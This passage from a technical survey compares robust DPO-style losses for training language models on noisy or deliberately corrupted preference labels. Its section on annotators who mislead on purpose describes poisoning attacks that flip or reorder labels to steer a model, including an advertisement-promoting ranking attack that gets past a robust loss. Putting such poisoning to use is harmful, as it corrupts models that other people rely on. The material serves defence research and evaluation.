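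with β′ positive. This is log-mean-exp at t = −β′, so the weights fall as the loss rises. The derivation, the gradient and the published code all agree on the sign. So does a small example in the paper, with losses of 0.1 and 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the first pair has twice the average weight and the second has almost none.

The confusion arises because the paper's formula picks the data weights that maximise the log-likelihood, which makes the loss as small as possible, whereas the adversary in an ordinary worst-case method picks the weights that make the loss as large as possible. This also affects the theoretical guarantee. The paper describes it as an upper bound on the loss under ideal data, but the proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which doesn't stop the loss from being high.

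At the default β′ = 1, exp(−ℓ) is p, the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, and the Dr. DPO loss is minus the log of the average p in the batch. The gradient with respect to each pair's margin is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is largest at a margin of zero and shrinks toward zero when the model strongly contradicts the label, as it does in UDPO.

Wu, Xie and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF for one pass, after flipping up to 40% of the labels at random. They measured how often each model gave the preferred test response the higher score:

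| Loss | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO led at every flip rate, but its advantage over DPO grew only from 2.6 points to 3.6. The Dr. DPO paper attributes the gain at a 0% flip rate to errors already in the data. Putting less pressure on difficult pairs could also help for reasons unrelated to errors, as IPO's good results on unflipped data suggested.

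GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's preferred answers 56.7% of the time with no added flips and 61.7% of the time with 40% flipped. This increase is hard to interpret, because accuracy fell and corrupting the labels shouldn't improve a model. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. At 40%, Dr. DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was slightly smaller than DPO's (7.96 compared with 8.32), so greater drift doesn't explain its advantage.

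*PLC-DPO* reports a less favourable result for Dr. DPO. The paper compared several robust losses with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using a reward model as judge, and Dr. DPO won 50.3% of comparisons on average. The paper was promoting its own method and used one fixed recipe for each method, so careful tuning might have improved Dr. DPO's result. Still, Dr. DPO's advantage doesn't seem to carry over reliably to other set-ups.

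### Correct, flipped or tied

Other methods judge each label more explicitly. *ROPO* (2024) alternates between training and filtering. The training loss suppresses the gradients of highly uncertain pairs, and the filter removes pairs with large training losses. Rejection sampling then recovers some of the information in the discarded prompts. In the *PLC-DPO* evaluation, ROPO beat DPO in 59.6% of comparisons after training on UltraFeedback, but in only 46.7% across all 57 combinations. The lowest win rate was 12.7%, so a filter that works on one dataset can evidently do serious damage on another.

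*RE-PO* (2025) uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model, to estimate how reliable each label is. For random flips, EM usually starts with a guess at the flip rate ε and uses it to compute c, the probability that a label is correct (the fraction e^Δ/(e^Δ + a) in UDPO's gradient). It then trains on c times the loss for the recorded label plus 1 − c times the loss for the opposite label. The average of 1 − c becomes the next guess at ε. In the batch with losses 0.3, 0.5 and 3.0, a guess of 0.2 gives c values of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.17, so the next guess is 0.35.

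The training step pushes the margin by c − p, the same as UDPO at the same ε. EM's advantage is that it learns the flip rate instead of requiring it as an input. The push still favours the recorded label, even for the third pair, where 83% of the weight is on the opposite label. The push there is +0.12 because the model already prefers the opposite answer so strongly that the loss for that answer is nearly flat.

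*RE-PO* reports substantial gains from adding its method to several existing losses. But its convergence theory assumes a perfectly calibrated model, one whose 80% predictions are right 80% of the time. An overconfident model would dismiss too many correct labels. In the *PLC-DPO* comparison, RE-PO averaged 49.2% against DPO.

PLC-DPO adds a third possibility, that the two responses are effectively tied. It measures how far each pair's margin lies from a running average, in standard deviations, and calls the result z. It then divides the pair among three actions:

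$$q_{\mathrm{correct}}\propto \pi_1 e^{z/T_1},\qquad q_{\mathrm{flipped}}\propto \pi_2 e^{-z/T_1},\qquad q_{\mathrm{tied}}\propto \pi_3 e^{-|z|/T_2}$$

The π values are starting weights, and T₁ and T₂ are PLC-DPO's own temperatures. The loss mixes DPO on the recorded label, DPO on the opposite label and a penalty that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO and adds the correction later, mainly on pairs where one action clearly dominates.

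Because z is relative, a pair can look flipped even when the model's ranking matches its label. If the average margin is 2, with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a z of −1.5. With equal starting weights and both temperatures at 1, 91% of that pair's weight goes to the flipped action. The average flipped weight is also not an estimate of the flip rate. In one experiment, it was 0.265 when the researchers had flipped 5% of the labels and 0.470 when they had flipped 30%.

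PLC-DPO had the best average in its own comparison, at 60.5%, followed by rDPO at 55.5%. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained using PLC-DPO with 30% of labels flipped won 61.9% of comparisons with a DPO model trained on unflipped data. ROPO won 56.9%, RE-PO 38.8% and Dr. DPO 33.8%. With so few prompts, the standard error on each figure is around 5 points, so PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO is uncertain, but its lead over RE-PO and Dr. DPO is clear.

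The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. The average win rate over DPO was 59.0% for the full version, 51.6% without the flipped action and 53.4% when the method only reduced the weight of doubtful pairs. This suggests that reversing labels helps more than reducing weight alone. However, these averages cover only the four test sets where the full method showed the clearest pattern. Without the delayed start and the confidence check, the average was 48.9%, slightly worse than DPO.

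### Learned weights and capped weights

The weighting rule can also be learned. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* trains a small network to set each pair's weight from the difference and the sum of its two scores. An inner training problem fits the language model to the weighted pairs, and an outer one adjusts the weighting network so that the resulting model does well on a separate objective.

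According to the theory, if the outer objective uses clean labels, ideal weights recover the preferences that DPO would learn from clean data. Most earlier methods of this kind need a set of fairly reliable labels. This method instead translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, then rewards models that give the same preference for both versions. On summaries and dialogue with randomly flipped preferences, its gains were largest at medium and high noise rates. But consistency is weaker evidence than a correct label, because a model that always prefers the longer answer will also be consistent.

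Winsorising, a much simpler safeguard from statistics, caps extreme values instead of removing them. At t = 1, the third pair in the example has a weight of 0.870. Capping it at twice the average weight reduces it to 0.667 and leaves 0.150 and 0.183 for the other two. This keeps some protection against a shift while limiting the damage from one wrong label. The cap should apply to the weight, not the loss, because an example whose loss is capped has no gradient and so drops out of training. No published study appears to have tested winsorised weights on ranked responses.

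### Telling a hard example from a wrong label

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, separate two quantities that the loss combines. They derive weights for individual tokens that minimise an upper bound on the bias from wrong labels:

$$w \propto \exp(-\lambda\,\eta\,G)$$

Here η is the chance that the label is flipped, G is the size of the token's gradient, and λ sets how strongly the weight is reduced. If η is zero, a large gradient is no reason to reduce the weight. Reducing the weight based on loss alone works only when a high loss is good evidence that the label is wrong, meaning that the model is more reliable than the annotator on that example.

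How often a high-loss pair is mislabelled depends on the data. Suppose that 5% of the pairs are hard, with correct labels that the model contradicts, and that the model orders the rest correctly. If annotators mislabelled 20% of the rest, 79% of the high-loss pairs would be wrong. If they mislabelled 2%, only 28% would be. The losses on these pairs could look identical in the two datasets, but giving them less weight would suit the first dataset, and giving them more weight would suit the second, at least if future users will ask more of the hard questions.

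Discounting can also strengthen a bias that most annotators share. Once a model has learned their bias towards longer answers, for example, the labels from careful annotators have high losses and get less weight. *PLC-DPO* flipped 20% of labels and checked for this kind of self-confirmation. A flipped pair had a higher flipped weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, and a longer period of plain DPO at the start didn't change this. That is better than chance but not accurate enough to reverse labels outright. If both groups' weights followed bell curves of equal width, only about 42% of the fifth of pairs with the highest flipped weights would be deliberately flipped ones, though some of the rest might contain natural errors.

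The most direct way to decide whether to discount high-loss examples is to have new annotators relabel perhaps 100 of them, along with 100 random examples, without seeing the original labels. If the new annotators mostly disagree with the original high-loss labels, discounting is reasonable. If they mostly agree, the model is wrong, and those examples deserve at least their normal weight. Agreement on about half suggests close calls or real disagreement, for which PLC-DPO's tied action makes more sense than discounting the examples or keeping their labels at normal weight or higher.

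The losses should come from a model that didn't train on those examples, since a memorised wrong label has a low loss. For example, you can split the data in half, train a model on each half and use each model to score the other half. If the high losses are concentrated in one annotator's work, carelessness is the more likely cause. If they are concentrated in one subject and several annotators agree on the labels, the subject is probably hard.

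When a dataset has both problems, a developer can give more weight to whole groups of prompts instead of single examples. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues describe an earlier method that computes a separate DPO loss for each group and minimises the loss under the worst-case weighting of the groups. One mislabelled pair has little effect on a large group's average, so this method is less likely to fit individual errors. However, the developer has to define the groups, and a group with unusually careless annotators would still get extra weight.

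### From pairs to full rankings

KLDPO, TV-DR-DPO and Dr. DPO need only one loss per example, so they can be extended to lists with the Plackett–Luce loss. Suppose a batch contains three lists, and in each the model scores responses A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. The annotators ranked the lists ABC, BAC and CAB. KLDPO at a temperature of 1 would give these rankings weights of 0.09, 0.21 and 0.69, while Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 would give them 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. Dr. DPO therefore discounts the ranking that puts C first much more than the one that only swaps A and B, which is sensible if the model's scores are right.

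The weights need an adjustment when lists differ in length. At the start of training, the loss on a list of K responses is log K!, which is 0.69 for a pair and 3.18 for a list of four. Dr. DPO would therefore give the longer list one twelfth of the pair's weight, and KLDPO would give it twelve times the pair's weight, before the model has learned anything about either. Subtracting log K! from each loss before computing the weights removes this difference.

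Methods that estimate whether a label is correct are harder to extend to rankings. ROPO's filter could remove whole rankings with high losses, but its training loss is for pairs. EM needs a model of which wrong orderings are likely. If wrong rankings are uniformly random, the likelihood loss that mixes P(σ) with 1/K! already gives the right multiplier for each ranking, and EM could also estimate ε. PLC-DPO's flipped action has no obvious equivalent for rankings, since a list of four responses has 23 other orderings. Applying it to each pair separately could produce a cycle. The learned weighting network would need to take all K scores as input, and its theory covers only two possible labels.

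A single weight per list also discounts the correct parts of a ranking. If the true order is ABC and an annotator returns CAB, A and B are still in the right order, but Dr. DPO discounts that pair along with the misplaced C. Zhu and colleagues make the same objection to giving every token in a response the same weight. For rankings, a developer could weight each Plackett–Luce choice separately. In this example, the first choice has a loss of 2.408 and the second only 0.313, so the discount would fall mainly on the mistake.

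## Defending against annotators who mislead on purpose

Random errors partly cancel out, because some push the model one way and some the other. An adversary who can change a fixed number of labels will instead choose changes that all push the model hard in the same direction. Researchers have shown that such changes can steer a trained model towards behaviour the adversary wants.

### Sabotage and exaggeration

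A saboteur wants the model to fail or to serve some outside purpose. A strategic annotator overstates a real preference so that the model will follow it more closely. Developers can only limit a saboteur's influence, but a strategic annotator may answer honestly if exaggerating gives them no advantage.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two annotators and two answers. Each answer has two features, which we can call accuracy and warmth. Answer P scores 0.5 on both, while answer Q scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. One annotator values only accuracy and the other only warmth, so P has the higher total, 1.0 compared with 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, P's total falls to 0.5 and the method picks Q, whose total is still 0.75.

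An annotator who prefers response Q to response P can mislead by exaggerating that preference. For example, under the Bradley–Terry model, their honest labels might favour Q 56% of the time and their exaggerated labels 68% of the time. Exaggerating makes the annotator look more consistent, so attention checks and repeated items won't expose the problem.

Annotators can also exaggerate through rankings. If an annotator's honest ranking is ABC and B is A's main rival, the annotator can report ACB to hurt B. When A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, this leaves the push on A unchanged but changes the push on B from +0.024 to −0.976. The same trick works in elections that use the Borda count, which gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that preference training often amounts to an implicit Borda count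 and lists strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

### How much harm each flip could do

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence for pairs that relies on the fact that flipping a label in DPO always changes its push on the margin by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability of p, the label pushes the margin up with strength 1 − p. The opposite label would push it down with strength p, so the total change is (1 − p) + p = 1.

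In a log-linear model, this push reaches the parameters through v, the features of the response labelled better minus the features of the other. Flipping pair i therefore shifts its gradient by the fixed vector βvᵢ. The length of that vector is the pair's harm score:

$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

A developer can compute every harm score before training. Flipping a pair reverses v without changing its length, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping it. A high score means that a wrong label on that pair would do a lot of damage, but the label may be correct.

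Trim-K removes the m pairs with the highest harm scores and trains on the rest with ordinary DPO. (The K in the name is Yang and colleagues' symbol for the attack budget, not the list length.) Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives the m most harmful ones less weight. If r is a pair's place in the harm ranking, with 1 the most harmful, its weight is

$$w=\begin{cases}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{m+1-r}{T}\right) & r\le m\\[4pt] 1 & r>m\end{cases}$$

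T is Soft-Trim-K's own temperature. Near zero it gives Trim-K, and at very large values it gives plain DPO. Because T counts places in the ranking, it should grow with m. Yang and colleagues use 5m/12. For large m, this gives the most harmful pair a weight of 0.09 and leaves the top m pairs with about 38% of their original weight. In PyTorch:

```python
def soft_trim_weights(harm, m, T):
    rank = harm.argsort(descending=True).argsort() + 1    # 1 = most harmful
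    return torch.exp(-(m + 1 - rank).clamp(min=0) / T)
```

The developer computes the weights once for the whole dataset and divides the weighted loss by their average.

### An example with five pairs

Suppose a model has one parameter, β is 1, and the dataset has five correctly labelled pairs. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so each label pushes the parameter by half the feature difference of its pair.

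| Pair | Feature difference | Harm score | Push with correct label | Push if flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The attacker may flip one label, so m = 1. The next table gives the average push on the parameter, with T = 1 for Soft-Trim-K.

| Attacker flips | Plain DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
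|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.340 | 0.200 | 0.259 |
| Pair 1 | −0.020 | 0.200 | 0.107 |
| Pair 2 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Pair 3 | 0.220 | 0.050 | 0.122 |

With plain DPO, flipping pair 1 changes the push by 0.36, enough to reverse the direction of training. Flipping a random pair would change it by only 0.15 on average. Trim-K makes pair 1 useless to the attacker, but the attacker can flip pair 2 instead, which stops training. The largest possible error, measured from the clean value of 0.340, therefore falls only from 0.36 to 0.34. Soft-Trim-K lowers it to 0.26 in this example.

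### Defence bias and surviving attack effect

Yang and colleagues split the total error into two parts. Defence bias is the change the defence would cause even if every label were correct. The surviving attack effect is the change the flips still cause once the defence is in place. When the attacker flips pair 2 in the example, Trim-K has a defence bias of 0.14 and a surviving attack effect of 0.20.

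For a dataset of N pairs, let S be the sum of the m highest harm scores and δ the next highest score. Whichever m labels the attacker flips, the error in Trim-K's gradient is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{m\delta+S}{N}}_{\text{defence bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{m\delta}{N-m}}_{\text{surviving attack effect}}$$

For Soft-Trim-K, let W be the sum of all the weights, D = N − W the total weight removed, and s̄ the average harm score. The corresponding bound is

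$$\frac{D\bar s+\sum_i(1-w_i)s_i}{W}+\frac{\Gamma}{W}$$

where Γ is the largest sum of weight times harm score over any m pairs.

These bounds don't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. With plain DPO, the attacker can change the gradient by at most S/N, which is always less than the bound for Trim-K (0.36 versus 0.72 in the example). The bound on the defence bias is loose because it assumes that every removed pair had the largest possible effect on the gradient, although pairs that the model already fits well have very little effect. Whether trimming helps depends on the actual bias, which the developer can't measure without clean labels.

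The analysis also covers the trained parameters. If training stays within a distance R of the reference parameters, and the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction there, the trained parameters differ from those produced by clean training by at most the gradient error divided by μ. Since μ can be tiny, Yang and colleagues also add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the reference parameters. The new bound is a weighted average of the old bound and R, so the penalty improves the guarantee only if the old bound was larger than R. Even then, the new bound is still larger than R, which is a weak guarantee because any two models within R of the reference are at most 2R apart.

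### Results under attack

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a log-linear model on fixed features from a small text-embedding network, using 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of Reddit replies. As a stress test, they flipped 30% of the labels, choosing them at random, by harm score, or with a targeted attack meant to steer the model toward a particular policy. The table shows the KL divergence from a model trained on the clean labels. Lower is better, but this measures closeness to that model rather than the quality of the answers.

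| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-harm flips | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
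| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the method removes. The remaining 0.018 is all defence bias, and trimming the same number of pairs from clean data gave the same figure. But the targeted attack placed only 42% of its flips among those pairs, and Trim-K did worse than plain DPO against that attack.

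Trim-K with the penalty did much better against the targeted attack, mostly because of the penalty. The penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it only to 0.118. The harm scores helped slightly, since removing the same number of pairs at random gave a result 0.009 worse.

rDPO, with the correct flip rate, was the best method for random flips and the worst for the targeted attack. Its correction assumes that flips are unrelated to the content of the pairs. KLDPO resisted the targeted attack better than any form of trimming, but its divergence was around 0.1 in every test, even without an attack. It may resist bad labels mainly by learning less from all labels.

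A smaller experiment used 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets and the same kind of targeted attack. Here the KL divergence covers only the two responses in each test pair, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty | Soft-Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
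| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

The penalised methods helped when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, but at 5% they did more damage than the attack itself. Trimming without the penalty never beat plain DPO when the attacker flipped 10% or more. A developer who expects a small attack therefore has little reason to use these methods as they stand.

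### When the attack budget is wrong

The guarantees hold only if m is at least the true number of flips. Yang and colleagues tested what happens in practice by fixing a targeted attack at 20% of the labels and varying the share of flipped labels that the defence assumed. Each entry gives the KL divergence for Trim-K, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Assumed share | SHP | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
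|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.074 / 0.039 | 0.082 / 0.064 | 0.048 / 0.030 |
| 8% | 0.081 / 0.038 | 0.087 / 0.063 | 0.052 / 0.030 |
| 32% | 0.089 / 0.036 | 0.110 / 0.063 | 0.060 / 0.029 |

The choice of m, which sets how many pairs are trimmed, hardly mattered with the penalty, but without it, trimming more pairs made the result worse even though the attack was real. When Yang and colleagues chose m on validation data, the unpenalised methods did best with m = 0 in 16 of 18 runs. Choosing m this way also used a model trained on clean labels, which a developer under attack wouldn't have.

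A more practical starting point is the number of labels that one annotator, or one group that could collude, could have supplied. For example, if no contractor provides more than 5% of the data, m = 0.05N covers any single dishonest contractor. Limiting each contractor's share also reduces the damage a dishonest one can do, without changing the loss.

These results may not carry over to full language models. When a model's features change during training, the effect of a flip changes too, so harm scores computed at the start become outdated. Yang and colleagues tested a small neural network with eight hidden units. Under a 30% attack, the divergence was 0.213 with DPO, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with Trim-K and the penalty. Recomputing the harm scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. For a large model, each update of the scores would require computing a separate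 gradient for every pair.

### A share of every list or a total budget

The robust ranking loss uses a radius ρ to limit the change to each list separately, rather than the total change across lists, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes a few rankings completely and leaves the others alone.

Suppose that ρ is 0.05 and an attacker changes 20 lists out of 1,000, all about one product. The correct ranking in each is ABC, but the attacker records CAB to put C, an advertisement, first. The worst-case term depends only on the model's scores, so the recorded ranking keeps 95% of its weight. If the model can fit these lists separately from the rest, training stops with C's score 2.30 above A's and A's score 2.99 above B's. The model then puts C first with a probability of 90%. The attack succeeds by changing only 2% of the lists, well below the 5% that ρ might seem to cover. A trimming method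 that removes 20 lists would help only if the attacker's lists were among the most harmful in the dataset.

The robust ranking loss can recover little when the recorded rankings are badly wrong, as the harshest test by Wu and colleagues shows. With top-rank errors in every training ranking, Qwen3-8B's Kendall correlation with clean rankings fell from 0.362 to 0.103 under the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss. The robust loss reached 0.146 at ρ = 0.05, recovering about a sixth of the drop, but only 0.076 at ρ = 0.10, which is worse than the ordinary loss.

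### Could trimming work for ranked lists?

Yang and colleagues cover only pairs, where flipping the preference shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. Most changes to a longer ranking don't have a fixed effect. Swapping A and B in the ranking ABC changes the push on A's score by −0.5 when all the scores tie, but by −0.88 when the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Swapping the last two responses does have a fixed effect, because it amounts to flipping a pair.

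It is still possible to limit the harm in advance. Let d be the largest distance between the features of any two responses in the list. At each place, the Plackett–Luce gradient compares the chosen response with a weighted average of those that remain. Changing the ranking doesn't affect the sum of the chosen features or the average at the first place. Each of the other K − 1 averages can move by at most d, so the gradient can shift by at most

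$$\beta\,(K-1)\,d$$

For a pair, this limit equals the harm score. A developer could rank whole lists by the limit and then trim or downweight them in the same way. The limit is probably loose for long lists, and no one appears to have published an experiment testing this method.

### Combining annotators

If several people judge the same responses, a developer can limit each person's influence before training, for example by using the median of their judgments instead of the mean. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last annotator claims 6 instead of 0.6, the mean rises from 0.4 to 1.48, but the median stays at 0.4.

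Kleine Buening and colleagues build a method for pairs on this idea. They fit a separate reward model to each annotator's labels and take the median of every parameter. To allow for estimation error, they then choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. With H annotators, n labels from each and F features, an annotator can gain by lying only in proportion to √(F/n). If everyone is honest, the loss in average satisfaction is at most of order

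$$\sqrt{F/H}+H\sqrt{F/n}$$

ignoring log factors and how well the data cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of annotators, so this guarantee needs many labels from each person. It also assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful for text, where adding detail usually adds length. The results are theoretical.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that can elect any of three or more candidates and never rewards lying must always choose one particular voter's favorite. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to show that a preference-training method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/H of the best possible average satisfaction, where H is the number of annotators.

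Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, get around the theorem for full rankings by assuming that honest voters follow a Mallows model. Their method approximately recovers the central ranking even if up to 10% of voters collude after seeing everyone else's rankings, and the error doesn't grow with the number of items. But it needs many rankings of the same items, at least in proportion to the square of the number of items, and most preference datasets have only a few per prompt. Liu and Moitra leave the Plackett–Luce model as an open question.

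For short lists, a simple majority vote on each pair may be enough. Suppose the true order is ABC and honest annotators follow a Mallows model with φ = 0.5. Two-thirds of them put A above B, and the same share put B above C. If 10% of all annotators collude to report CBA, the correct order still gets 60% of the vote on each of those pairs. With many annotators, the colluders would need to make up a quarter of the group to overturn either result, but with only three annotators, two colluders can always outvote the honest one.

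### Paying for honest rankings

Developers can also make honesty more profitable. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying an annotator according to how many pairs they rank in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. If the peer is honest, no other ranking gives the annotator a better chance of reaching any payment level than a truthful one, so the incentive also works for people who dislike risk. The proof covers full rankings, top-k choices and rankings of part of a list, under models that include Mallows and Plackett–Luce. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) describes an earlier method that pays for individual comparisons.

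The incentive to rank honestly can be weak when rankings are noisy. With three responses and the same Mallows noise, an honest annotator agrees with an honest peer on an average of 1.75 of the three pairs, while someone who answers at random agrees on 1.50. A developer may have to base most of the pay on agreement, rather than on completed rankings, to make honest ranking worthwhile.

The guarantee also assumes that annotators judge the responses independently and have no outside signal to coordinate on. If everyone ranked the responses in the order shown on the screen, they would agree perfectly. Showing each annotator a different order prevents this, but annotators could still coordinate by ranking the responses by length. Payment also won't deter a saboteur who cares more about influencing the model than about the money. And if annotators hold sincerely opposed views, those in the minority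 may earn more by reporting what they think the majority prefers.

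## Testing whether the robust loss helped

A robust loss can make a model worse, because it weakens or distorts the training signal even when the rankings are right. The only way to find out whether it helped is to train the same model with and without it and compare the results. The expected gain is often no larger than the difference between two training runs with the same loss, so the comparison takes some care.

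### Setting up the comparison

An experimenter should set aside the test prompts before adding errors, and then corrupt only the training rankings, because a model tested on corrupted rankings scores higher for reproducing the errors. Every loss should use the same corrupted rankings, and a pairwise loss should take its pairs from them. For example, if the true ranking is ABC and a top-rank error records CAB, DPO should train on the wrong pairs C over A and C over B. The test rankings may still contain natural errors. UltraFeedback's rankings come from GPT-4's scores, so "clean" there means only that nobody added errors.

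One set of runs should have no added errors, since a robust loss may hurt results on good data more than it improves them on bad data. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) tests DPO-PRO, a robust version of DPO, at several noise levels. With a language model as judge, DPO-PRO scored slightly worse than the baselines at low noise and better at high noise. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO also beat the robust methods at designing reward functions when the labels had no noise. Testing several levels of error shows where a robust loss starts to help. Li and colleagues moved their simulated annotator gradually from unbiased to worst case, and their robust loss began to do better than the alternatives about 23% of the way along.

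A robust loss that handles one kind of label error may not handle another. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that fit badly, on Pythia-2.8B. Dr. DPO beat DPO when labels were flipped at random. But when 20% of labels were flipped depending on response length, Dr. DPO ordered 49.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 54.3% for DPO. When 40% were flipped this way, Dr. DPO fell to 44.9%, which is worse than guessing. A test for ranked lists should include at least near-tie swaps, top-rank errors, and any error pattern that relabelling has revealed in the real data.

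Every loss also needs the same amount of tuning. If the robust loss gets five trial settings, the ordinary loss should get five too, perhaps varying β and the learning rate. Wu and colleagues chose the settings for KLDPO and TV-DR-DPO using one small model and near-tie swaps in 40% of rankings, then kept those settings for every other test. The main comparison reuses the best tuning scores as its results for that condition, so those results aren't an independent test. Their own loss appears at two radii, so it has two chances to get the best score.

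### What each measure misses

The Kendall correlation for one list is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, a correlation of 0.362 means that the model orders 68% of pairs correctly. Top-1 accuracy is the share of lists where the model scores the best response highest. NDCG gives each response a value, divides it by the log (base 2) of one plus its place in the model's ranking, adds up the results and divides by the best possible total.

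The table compares the three measures when the true ranking is ABC. For NDCG, the responses have values of 2, 1 and 0.

| Model's ordering | Kendall correlation | Top-1 | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ACB | 0.33 | 1 | 0.95 |
| BAC | 0.33 | 0 | 0.86 |
| BCA | −0.33 | 0 | 0.76 |
| CAB | −0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| CBA | −1 | 0 | 0.62 |

If the correct ranking is ABC, the Kendall correlation is the same for ACB and BAC, although only BAC puts the wrong response first. Top-1 accuracy measures only whether the first response is correct. NDCG is high even for a useless model, since random orderings average 0.81 here. On clean UltraFeedback rankings, Qwen3-0.6B had an NDCG of 0.879 with the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss and 0.787 at ρ = 1, where the annotator's ranking has no effect. A change of 0.01 is about a ninth of that difference.

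Which loss scores better can depend on the measure. When 40% of rankings had top-rank errors, the robust ranking loss at ρ = 0.05 raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's Kendall correlation from 0.214 to 0.232 but lowered its top-1 accuracy from 35.3% to 32.7%.

All three measures test how a model scores existing responses, not how well it writes. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) plots win rate against DPO loss for many possible models and finds pairs where the model with the lower loss also has the lower win rate. A win rate measures the writing directly, but it depends on the opponent and on the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers. The win rate also doesn't show what got worse. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) separately tracks pairs that the reference model ordered correctly and the trained model gets wrong. That count is worth adding to any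 comparison, because a small net gain can conceal many new mistakes.

### The offline comparison on UltraFeedback

Wu and colleagues trained four models on fixed lists of four responses and measured the Kendall correlation with clean test rankings.

| Model | Added errors | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
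| | Near-tie, 40% | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
| | Near-tie, 100% | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| | Top-rank, 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| | Top-rank, 100% | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| | Near-tie, 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| | Near-tie, 100% | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| | Top-rank, 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
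| | Top-rank, 100% | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | None | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| | Near-tie, 40% | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.266 | 0.235 |
| | Near-tie, 100% | 0.209 | 0.236 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| | Top-rank, 40% | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.232 | 0.219 |
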